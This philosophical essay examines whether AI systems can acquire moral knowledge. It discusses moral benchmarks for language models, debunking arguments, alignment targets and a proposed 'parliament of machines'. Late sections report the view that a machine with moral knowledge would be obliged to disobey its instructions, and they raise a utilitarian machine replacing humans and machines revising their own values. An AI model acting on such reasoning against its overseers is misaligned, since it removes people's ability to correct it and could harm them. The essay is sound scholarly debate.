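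Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that these models have "latent moral reasoning capacities". The models do seem to have learned a lot about morality from ordinary text, but they had no such capacity before training, so it isn't innate. Both collections of questions had also been public for years when companies trained these models, so the training data may have included some of the answers.

A set of labels can also be coherent without being true, because it may reflect something other than right and wrong, such as what sounds polite. Reflective equilibrium has the same weakness. If the models had been trained only on what slaveholders wrote, the most coherent set of labels might have marked slavery as acceptable.

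A model's training data also affects how well it can estimate people's moral views. In *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, Dolan (2026) reports a study by Aliah Zewail and three colleagues that used survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The survey covered six areas of morality, including care, equality and loyalty to one's group. The researchers asked several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how an average person in each country would answer.

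The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as Canada care about morality and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers found the same pattern when they used local languages both to survey 4,666 people in nine countries and to question the models.

These are older models, and newer ones may do better. Their mistakes are also about what people think, so if morality is objective, a model could be wrong about what Nigerians value and still be right about how we should treat each other. But the designers of a machine that learns morality from people's testimony should worry if most of that testimony comes from one part of the world.

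### How much a machine reads and a child hears

Dwyer, Hauser and Mikhail argue that children make moral distinctions they could not have learned from experience alone. Language models make many of the same distinctions without an innate moral grammar. Does this refute the argument?

It does refute the strongest version, that no learner could acquire such distinctions without innate moral principles. But the usual version is about children, who get much less evidence. A child who hears ten million words a year has heard 50 million by the age of five. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is at least 200,000 times as much as the child has heard. Unlike what the child has heard, the training text probably includes court judgments, advice columns and philosophers' explanations of why the principle of double effect forbids Frank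 to push the man off the footbridge.

Delphi's accuracy after little training seems more relevant. It reached 86.9 per cent after training on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, fewer than 2,000. But Delphi was built on a model that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so this shows only that a learner with that much prior training can pick up a new task from few examples.

The comparison only partly favours the nativist, because a child has evidence that a language model lacks. She sees other children cry, gets hit herself, and can ask her mother why.

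A nativist can also say that models learned from the writing of people who have innate moral principles, and that this writing reflects those principles. If so, the fact that a model can learn moral truths from text isn't evidence that humans learn them the same way.

A fairer test would train a model only on recordings of what adults say to and around young children, then check whether it distinguishes harming someone as a means from harming someone as a side effect. If it did, nativists would have to give up the claim that children's evidence is too poor. A failure wouldn't show that nativists were right, since children learn from much more than words. The model would also need the general assumptions about rules that Nichols's learners bring to their examples.

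### Predicting what people call wrong

An anthropologist might learn to predict perfectly which foods the people of an island consider taboo, without thinking it wrong to eat them. A language model might be in the same position. Its training rewards it for predicting what people write, whether or not what they write is true.

Most tests can't show whether a model can apply moral principles correctly or only reflects people's values. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers mainly check whether models match human judgements. *Position* (2026) treats reflecting values and applying principles as separate questions, and says that researchers have neglected whether models can apply principles correctly. A model can know that people value both honesty and kindness without being able to work out when a doctor may lie to a patient.

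*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related problem that Julia Haas and colleagues raised and named the facsimile problem. A model can give acceptable answers without being able to give them for the right reasons, and it might imitate moral reasoning so well that its answers alone don't show whether it is doing any. Models can also answer from incompatible points of view, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A model may condemn euthanasia when asked to reply as a Catholic bishop, then defend it when asked to reply as a utilitarian. It is hard to say which answer, if either, expresses what the model believes.

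In the second stage of training, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, a separate program learns to predict their preferences, and engineers adjust the model to give answers that this program scores highly. The model becomes more likely to express some moral views than others when nobody asks it to play a role. But people may prefer an answer because it flatters them. If the people giving feedback all approved of slavery, the same training would produce a model that approved of it too.

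If people can learn moral truths from a reliable friend, as Eleanor did, a machine could perhaps still learn them from reliable writers and reliable feedback. But Eleanor picked one friend she has good reason to trust, whereas a language model is trained on the writing of both Frederick Douglass and the people who defended slavery. For it to learn from Douglass that slavery is wrong, something has to make it rely on his writing rather than theirs. If only the preferences of the people who trained it do that, then whether it gains moral knowledge depends on whether those people have it.

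### Learning from what happens

A machine could try to learn moral truths from the effects of actions rather than from people's opinions. If people can learn what is good by observing what meets human needs, as Boyd thinks, a machine should be able to do so too, and with far more data.

Suppose a health service gives a computer the records of ten million patients. The computer finds that old people whom nurses visit at home are less lonely, eat better and go into hospital less often. If Boyd is right, it has learned that the visits are good, and it might find connections between human needs that no doctor has noticed. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) mentions a similar proposal, that an AI could infer moral facts from measures of health, happiness and social welfare. Lu sees advantages in the proposal but warns that such measures may not capture everything we mean by goodness.

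Lenman's objection applies here too. If the designers tell the computer to raise average health as cheaply as possible, it may find that spending improves health most among people who are nearly well, and recommend spending less on severely disabled patients. The records don't show whether average health is the right thing to raise. The designers have to decide that, and a different decision would lead the computer to different conclusions about what is good.

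Lu describes how the program AlphaGo and its successors learned to beat the best human players at Go, at first partly from human games and later by playing against themselves. They could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won. A machine could simulate a million human lives, but there are no agreed rules for scoring them.

Lu also imagines military drones that get better at not killing medics and reporters as they train in simulations. Lu doesn't count this as moral reflection, because the drones are only learning to earn more points. They would learn to kill medics just as readily if the designers changed the scoring to reward it.

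If people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, a machine that feels nothing could not learn this the same way and would have to rely on what people tell it.

### Lu's case against current models

Lu thinks that none of today's models reasons about morality. The aim of the paper is to say when an AI would have an ethics of its own, not just one its designers imposed on it, and Lu proposes three conditions:

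- **Moral reasoning:** it can work out which moral principles it should follow, as well as apply principles it has been given.
- **Moral intentionality:** it intends to do what is right because of principles it has worked out for itself.
- **Moral reflection:** it can examine its own principles critically and revise them when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu says current language models fail the first condition because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word and can't derive principles for themselves. They fail the second because they refuse harmful requests only because others have constrained them to. They fail the third because training by reward and punishment changes their behaviour without any reflection.

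The second condition doesn't matter for knowledge, because a torturer can know that torture is wrong and intend to do it anyway. The other two do matter, because a machine that could meet them might gain moral knowledge that nobody had taught it.

Lu's argument about the first condition is weak. Lu says that the conditions concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and gives the example of AlphaGo, which picks whichever move gives it the best chance of winning but still has insight into the game. If that's right, we have to judge whether a language model reasons by looking at what it can do, and the fact that it works by predicting words can't show that it doesn't.

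Lu cites evidence that the "thoughts" some models write out before answering are a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. This suggests that the written reasoning isn't always what produces the answer. But most people who judged Denise differently from Frank couldn't give an adequate reason for it, and we don't conclude that they can't reason about morality.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) builds on MoReBench, a test made up of moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed 10 to 30 points that a good answer should satisfy, and strong models satisfied only about 60 to 75 per cent of them. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) contrasts the test with those in fields that have objectively correct answers. A moral realist would say that morality has such answers too, but we have no answer key, so MoReBench assesses how a model reasons instead of what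 it concludes.

Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair, because the philosophers had written lists while the models had written essays, so they asked models to write lists too. In 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. Points that only the models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

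They then had GPT-5.4 check the philosophers' lists against MoReBench's own rule that each point should be one that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to points that broke the rule, and another model reviewed the changes. This process changed 44 per cent of the points, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

These results make it harder to say that models merely repeat verdicts, but a long list can cover more ground than an essay without showing better judgement. GPT-5.4 also helped rewrite the test it took, and models did the marking. Small models did almost as well as the best ones, with LLaMA 3.2 3B covering 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points. Either listing moral considerations is easy, or the test misses much of what makes moral reasoning hard. Nobody has given people the same essay task, so we don't know how well they would do.

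Listing considerations is also only part of moral reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) say that a reasoner must also give each consideration the right weight, reach a coherent judgement and notice when important information is missing. They object that most tests use scenarios that already highlight what matters morally. In life, a manager has to notice for himself that an employee who keeps arriving late may be caring for a sick parent. Zhu and Lazar also mention a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. People are vulnerable to this too, but a reasoner who often changes her mind for no good reason has less claim to know the answer.

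The evidence therefore supports the claim, which Zhu and Lazar accept, that nobody has shown that current models judge for the right reasons. It doesn't establish Lu's stronger conclusion that they can't reason about morality. Lu's demand that a reasoner derive its own principles may also be too strict, because most people learned theirs from their parents rather than deriving them. Lu might reply that people can question what they learned. A model can do something like this within a conversation, by withdrawing a principle when a user points out a counterexample. But it may also withdraw a good principle because the user sounds annoyed, and it will usually return to the original principle in its next conversation.

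### Mathematics and morals

The rationalists' comparison of morality with mathematics suggests an argument that machines could find moral truths too:

1. People can discover mathematical truths by reasoning, without observing them.
2. Machines can discover mathematical truths too, including some that no human had found.
3. People can also discover moral truths by reasoning.
4. Whatever allows a machine to reason its way to mathematical truths would allow it to reason its way to moral ones.
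5. So a machine could discover moral truths by reasoning, perhaps including some that no human has found.

The second premise is true. In 1996 a program written by William McCune settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems have since proved new results in research mathematics. Rationalists and their critics disagree about the third premise. The fourth is doubtful even if the rationalists are right.

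AlphaProof shows why. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that allows a computer to check whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. When Lean accepts a proof, AlphaProof's training makes it more likely to try similar steps in future. AlphaProof can therefore practise on millions of problems without anyone telling it the answers. (Not every machine-made proof is in a formal language, and mathematicians have to check the others themselves.)

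A computer can check part of a moral argument in the same way. It can confirm that if slaves are property, and owners may sell their property, then owners may sell their slaves. But it can't find out that the conclusion is false because slaves are not property. Mathematics also has unproved starting points, but mathematicians mostly agree on the usual axioms, and a proof is a discovery about what follows from them. In morality, people often disagree about the starting points themselves. A machine that practised on moral arguments would get better at reasoning from whatever premises it had, good or bad.

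Someone might hope that a machine could find better premises by looking for patterns in many moral traditions. Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025), in *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, suggests that future AI systems might find moral patterns that people cannot see. He admits that similar successes so far have come in formal fields with well-defined structures, and that extending them to ethics is hypothetical. To count as what he calls a moral meta-pattern, a principle must appear in different cultures, be internally consistent, apply to new cases and remain stable as circumstances change. But for most of history, the principle that women should obey men would have largely met these standards.

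Machines could still discover something important about morality by finding out which principles conflict. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a single ranking can meet a few conditions that all seem fair. Two of them are that no single voter always gets her way, and that if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group. Tobias Nipkow published a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 2009. Anyone who thought that fairness required all of Arrow's conditions has to give up at least one or conclude that no such method is fair. A machine might prove many similar theorems about our moral principles, each showing that we are wrong about something but not which principle to give up.

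Machines have a better chance of knowing moral truths if Audi is right that understanding a self-evident claim can justify believing it. Language models can apply the claim that torture for fun is wrong to particular cases and distinguish it from similar claims. If that is all understanding involves, a model could be justified in believing the claim, and could know it if the belief were based on that understanding. We can't currently tell whether a model's belief has that basis, because the model was also trained on many statements that torture is wrong.

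Experiments could help distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train a model on text from which they had removed every moral judgement but left the descriptions of what people do and how it affects them. They could then teach it the word "wrong" with a few examples about lying and stealing, and ask it whether torture is wrong. Removing every trace of moral opinion from so much text would be very difficult. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from a society where everybody accepted slavery, and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. If it did, and gave good reasons, it would have reached a moral conclusion that Rosen's ancient slaveholder did not reach.

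If a machine concluded that slavery is wrong, we would recognise its success only because we already think so. If it also concluded that having children is wrong, we would have to judge its argument by our own moral beliefs, as we do with any philosopher's.

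## Whether machines' moral beliefs would be reliable, and whether machines would act on them

A language model that condemns slavery may be right, but we can explain its answer without assuming that slavery is wrong. Its training text includes many condemnations of slavery, and the people who rated its answers probably preferred the ones that condemned it. Debunkers explain human moral beliefs in much the same way, but they appeal to natural selection instead of training text and ratings.

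### A debunking argument for machines

Applied to a model, the debunkers' argument would be:

1. A model's training text and its raters' approval explain its moral judgements.
2. Neither explanation needs any moral truths. People could have written the same text and approved of the same answers even if those answers were false.
3. The model has no other way to find out which of its moral judgements are true.
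4. So if moral realism is true, the model's moral judgements are true only by luck, and it has no moral knowledge.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found moral categories in models' internal activity, which suggests that a model can pick up moral ideas from large amounts of text without explicit moral teaching. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that the people who rate models' answers during training are not usually experts in ethics and may favour an answer because of its formatting or confident tone. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that training on these ratings teaches models "moral ventriloquism", meaning that they learn to talk like morally mature people without developing as people do.

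The second step is less secure. A model outputs that Paris is in France because its training text contains that claim, and the text contains it because Paris is in France. The truth therefore indirectly explains the model's answer. If the injustice of slavery helps explain why Frederick Douglass condemned it, as Railton's account implies, then it also helps explain why a model trained on his writing generates text condemning it. If it doesn't, the model has the same problem we already had. Either way, the ratings may add errors.

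It makes little difference that machines did not evolve. Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, argues that no evolutionary explanation is essential to Street's argument. He relates the argument to an older challenge from the philosophy of mathematics, which is to explain how our beliefs could match facts that have no effect on us. If a realist can't explain this for people, they can't explain it for machines that learn from people.

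*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) concludes that arguments from training history do not decisively show that models have no beliefs at all. The same caution applies to using training history to argue that models lack moral knowledge. A child may have learned to add because her parents praised her, but she can still see for herself that two and two make four. Training might likewise have given a model the ability to assess moral reasons, in which case the third step would be false.

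### Which replies work for machines

Many realists say that people can correct their evolved beliefs by reflection. Similarly, a model might correct what it has learned by checking whether it fits together. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, describes the hope that models could fill gaps and correct errors in their training data this way, because truths support one another. For example, a model can reject a web page's claim that the Nile flows south because it conflicts with much else in the data about Egypt and the Mediterranean. But Queloz also reports that philosophers have found reasons to doubt that truth is always so systematic, and he discusses the challenge this creates for modelling normative subjects such as ethics, where values like honesty and kindness can conflict.

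Another reply is that we could not easily have had different moral beliefs. This is much harder to defend for machines. Even if Schloss is right that only animals like us could evolve moral judgement, engineers can give the same program different values by hiring different people to rate its answers.

Suppose, though, that every company was certain to train its models to condemn slavery. The models' belief could not easily have been false, but they still might not know that slavery is wrong. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) argues that if knowledge is an achievement, information can undermine a belief without giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. On this view, a model that is right about slavery only because Douglass was right may have achieved nothing. But learning a fact from an atlas is often no more of an achievement, and we usually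 call that knowledge.

Enoch's third-factor explanation would need a new third factor to cover machines. A realist might say that it is at least somewhat good for people to get answers they approve of, and that ratings push models towards such answers. But people can also approve of false moral answers, as a slaveholder does when told that he treats his slaves well. Crummett and Swenson's reply relies on a creator who knows the moral truths, and machines have no such creator.

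In one respect, machines are easier to correct than we are, because we can check their moral judgements against our own, just as someone who may be colour-blind can ask another person what colour a chair is. This will expose flattery and racism, but not the mistakes that a model has learned from us and we still make.

### Choosing a machine's values

People who build powerful machines have to decide what values to give them, even if they doubt their own. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask how debunking arguments affect this decision. Researchers call the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values alignment, and Dale and Saad distinguish four kinds of target for it:

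- Psychological targets describe people's states of mind. A machine might do what people want, or what they would want if they had all the facts.
- Procedural targets are the results of a procedure, such as a referendum on what values the machine should have.
- Direct normative targets state the values themselves, such as benefiting all sentient beings.
- Indirect normative targets pick out values without stating them, such as whatever the true moral theory recommends.

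These targets can overlap, since what people would want after reasoning carefully is both psychological and procedural. Engineers like to use people's preferences because social scientists know how to measure them. But some people are sadists, and Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record gives us reason to fear a machine that shares our preferences. A direct normative target avoids this problem only if we choose the right one.

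With an indirect target, the machine has to work out for itself which moral theory is true. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that moral realism, even if true, provides no method for deriving the correct values from data about human behaviour.

The right target may also depend on what the machine can do. Dale and Saad see nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only its owner. A machine that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims.

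They then consider what they call the Ambitious evolutionary debunking argument (EDA). Its premise is that evolution produced our values without tracking moral truth, and its conclusion is that our values are deeply and universally mistaken in a way we can't correct. If this is right, we can't even make a reasonable guess about what values to give a machine. Telling it to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction also depends on a value judgement.

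The conclusion is too strong, because an undercutting defeater would weaken our justification for our values without showing that they are mistaken. Dale and Saad themselves say that arguments against all our values are arguably the least plausible kind.

Even so, they think an unsound debunking argument can matter to someone choosing a machine's values. Suppose our values are correct, but an engineer has misleading evidence that the Ambitious EDA is a good argument. Dale and Saad deny that she should give the machine her values anyway. She is like Alex, who shouldn't trust his eyes after hearing about the drug in his coffee, even though the geese he sees are real.

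Some philosophers would disagree, because they think what a person ought to do doesn't depend on her evidence. On their view, the engineer should give the machine the correct values, whatever she has reason to believe. Others think people should follow whichever moral theory they find most probable. On this view, if the engineer's confidence in her favourite theory falls from 60 to 20 per cent, and her confidence in its closest rival falls from 30 to 10, she should still follow her favourite. Dale and Saad object that both views can ignore how much is at stake. If her favourite theory slightly supports building the machine but the rival implies that building it would be a catastrophe, it seems reckless to ignore the rival.

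If the Ambitious EDA removes the engineer's reason to trust *any* of her values, it also removes her reason to think that she ought to be cautious. Narrower arguments avoid this problem. For example, if an argument undermined only the belief that digital minds matter less than human ones, the engineer could still use her other values to decide how to treat digital minds.

### Machines that encounter debunking arguments

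A capable machine may encounter these arguments on its own and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that engineers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, because the premises are scattered throughout human writing. A machine that noticed the arguments were missing might infer that somebody had hidden a good reason to change its values.

Training machines to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since they could quickly lose the values we gave them. Training them to accept only good ones is difficult because they might draw the wrong lesson. For example, a machine might learn that our bias in favour of our own species comes from tribal instincts, and conclude that friends and family don't matter, because our concern for them has a similar origin. It might also notice that its own values came from humans, who are products of natural selection and often influence others without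 regard to the truth.

Dale and Saad think that machines should err on the side of changing their values too little. Responding well to debunking arguments would not make a dangerous machine safe, but responding badly could make a safe one dangerous. They propose a parliament of machines:

1. Engineers assemble several AI systems that differ in their design, training or instructions.
2. The systems vote on what to do, and none of them can act alone.
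3. The parliament acts only if a majority, or perhaps every member, agrees.
4. People can correct the parliament's mistakes by changing its members.

The hope is that an argument that misleads one member won't mislead them all, so that when the parliament fails, it will usually be by doing nothing. Dale and Saad suggest a test with three copies of GPT-4, which engineers would adjust so that one responds as a utilitarian, one as a defender of strict moral duties and one as a believer in common-sense morality. The researchers would show them fabricated evidence that evolution gave us the belief that early death is bad, for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no.

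If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of being misled, the chance that all three are misled is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If they all have the same weakness, the chance is still 1 in 10. Three copies of GPT-4 share most of their training, so giving them different opinions may not make their mistakes independent. Requiring everyone to agree also blocks good proposals. If each member has an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a good proposal, all three will support it only about 73 per cent of the time.

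Dale and Saad also acknowledge that running several systems takes more computing power, though they think the increase is small compared with what training requires. If the members debate before voting, they might collude or fall into groupthink. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when a machine is driving on a motorway.

The parliament can also be wrong. If a slaveholding society had built one from systems that learned their morality there, a single member could have blocked a proposal to free the slaves. The parliament protects us from sudden changes in a machine's values, but only people who already have roughly the right values should want that much protection.

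### When a machine agrees with us

Independence also matters when a machine agrees with our moral judgements. Sekatskaya compares morality to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial can all prove the same theorem. If moral truths are like that, she thinks, there is a decent chance that humans and machines will come to agree about them. Someone might conversely treat such agreement as evidence for realism.

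A person and a machine both answer yes to a moral question on which we had thought yes and no equally likely. Each is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. How confident should we be that they are right?

- If they judge independently, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Given that they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/0.68, or about 94 per cent.
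- If the machine merely copies the person, they always agree, so their agreement tells us nothing new. The figure stays at 80 per cent.
- If the machine copies the person on half of all questions and judges independently on the rest, the figure is 0.72/0.84, or about 86 per cent.

If an independent machine disagreed with the person, we would have no reason to favour either, and our confidence in the person's belief would fall to 50 per cent. Anyone who would take the machine's agreement as support should accept this loss of confidence too.

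None of this shows that realism is true, because the calculation assumes that the question has a right answer and that both of them are good at finding it. Agreement would support realism only if it were more likely when realism is true than when it is false, but a machine that learned its moral opinions from our writing would agree with us either way.

Agreement with an independent machine would be stronger evidence of reliability. Two independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time agree on a yes-or-no question with probability 0.68, compared with 0.5 for two judges whose answers are unrelated. The first pair is therefore (0.68/0.5)¹⁰, or about 22, times as likely to agree on all of ten separate questions.

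That would be good evidence that something was leading them to the same answers, but that something might not be an objective moral truth. Sekatskaya also describes how similar norms could develop separately, just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. Machines that had to cooperate might adopt the same rule for the same reason.

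Today's models are not independent judges. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' judgements on 500 short moral cases. Three leading models agreed with the majority of the human judges on 88 to 89 per cent of cases, and with one another on an average of 91 per cent. Both people and models also picked the principles behind some of their verdicts, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. In cases about everyday morality, the principles picked by two leading models overlapped by an average of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people and 0.35 for a person and a model.

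Similar training probably explains much of the agreement among the models. Treating them as three separate witnesses would be like the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of buying more copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true. A model isn't independent of us just because it gives different reasons, since it could have learned the verdict from us and attached a reason afterwards.

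To make a machine's agreement with us independent, engineers would have to keep human moral opinions out of both its training text and its ratings. They might use no human text at all, and instead train a group of programs in a simulated world where the programs have to share food. Suppose the programs start to punish any program that takes more than its share, and use the signal "zug" for taking too much. We might translate "zug" as "wrong", but it could just mean "likely to be punished". If we choose "wrong" because the programs apply the signal to acts that we condemn, we can't treat their agreement with us as a discovery, because our translation guaranteed it.

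We could avoid the need for a translation by removing all moral judgements from a model's training text and then teaching it the word "wrong" with a few examples. Its later judgements could still be independent of ours, just as two doctors who learned from the same teacher what measles is can examine a patient independently. But a few examples of wrong acts fit many different rules. If our examples are lying to friends and stealing from neighbours, the model might take "wrong" to mean "damaging to trust within the group". If it then says that enslaving foreigners is not wrong, it may not be disagreeing with us, just as the people of Moral Twin Earth may not be.

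More examples would make it clearer that the machine means what we mean, but would also give it more of our opinions to copy. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing examples unrelated to the questions they plan to ask, but they probably can't remove it.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

A machine that knew slavery was wrong might still help a slaveholder. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips might use people's bodies as raw material.

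The thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if more intelligent machines usually behave better. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report growing evidence that more capable models are closer to human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say capable models without such training don't show the same alignment. They also quote the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who asks how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

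Some realists think that moral knowledge, unlike skill at chess, motivates whoever has it. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have argued that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who is aware of them. If they are right, a machine that understood why it is wrong to kill people would have some motivation not to kill them.

But people often seem to know that something is wrong and not care, like a con man who robs a widow of her savings. A defender of Nagel's view could reply that the con man knows only what other people *call* wrong, as an anthropologist can predict which foods are taboo. This reply is hard to refute, but it isn't reassuring about machines. A machine that could predict everything we call wrong, but lacked the kind of knowledge that motivates, would be as dangerous as one that knew what was wrong and didn't care.

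Motivation can also be too weak to change what someone does. A smoker may want to stop and still light another cigarette. Sekatskaya makes the related point that recognising an obligation is different from being compelled to fulfil it.

There is some evidence that models' choices don't always match their moral talk. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that some models justified their choices with reasoning typical of an advanced stage of moral development, while the choices were typical of a much lower stage. This is only weak evidence that the models *knew* better, since they may only have learned to sound mature.

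Locke thought that people are born with appetites that constantly influence what they do, but with no moral knowledge. A machine might instead learn a great deal about morality but have nothing like sympathy to make it act on what it knew. Its designers would then have to give it some concern for others as well as moral beliefs.

### What would make a machine change its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the machine in Bostrom's example would give up its goal of making paperclips. They reason that if it is better than people at almost every kind of thinking, it must also be better at ethics, so it should realise that making paperclips doesn't justify killing everyone. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think about whether to change its goal but would rarely do so.

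Suppose the machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it should almost always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the first machine's paperclips unless it agrees to preserve ecosystems, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine agrees because that is the best way to get more paperclips.

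If we told such a machine that killing everyone would reduce the amount of happiness in the world, Häggström thinks it might accept this and reply, "Yes, but so what". He says that we could rely on moral truth to change its mind only if three things were true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. (Häggström calls this a kind of moral cognitivism, though the term usually means only that moral judgements express beliefs.)
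- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he doesn't estimate its probability. Suppose someone thinks the first claim is 60 per cent likely, the second is 60 per cent likely if the first is true, and the third is 50 per cent likely if the first two are. The chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18 per cent. So a person can be fairly confident of moral realism and still think it unlikely that moral truth will make machines behave well.

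Häggström admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because he assumes that a machine could have paperclips as a stable final goal. That assumption would be false if all three claims were true.

His reasoning also fits a machine with one clear goal better than it fits a language model, which may have several loosely connected concerns. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, suggests that some AI systems might revise their goals by reflecting on them, though he knew of no tests of whether they can. A model that cared about both honesty and kindness might come to care more about honesty after thinking about cases where they conflict. But, as with reflective equilibrium in people, the result would depend on what it cared about at the start.

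If all three of Häggström's claims were true, machines would act on the moral truth even when people told them not to. Sekatskaya says a machine that was a genuine moral agent would be obliged to disobey us if it discovered that our instructions conflicted with objective morality. Such a machine would have been right to refuse to help slaveholders, for example.

A machine that acted on the true moral theory might also be bad for us. Häggström discusses a possibility Bostrom raised, that the true theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A machine that acted on this theory might convert as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the machine would have a reason to replace us. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky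 Way and the machine converts the other galaxies.

Most people will think that any theory with this result must be false. They may be right, but natural selection would have given us a strong attachment to our own survival whether or not the true moral theory supports it. A machine that took debunking arguments seriously might therefore give this objection little weight.
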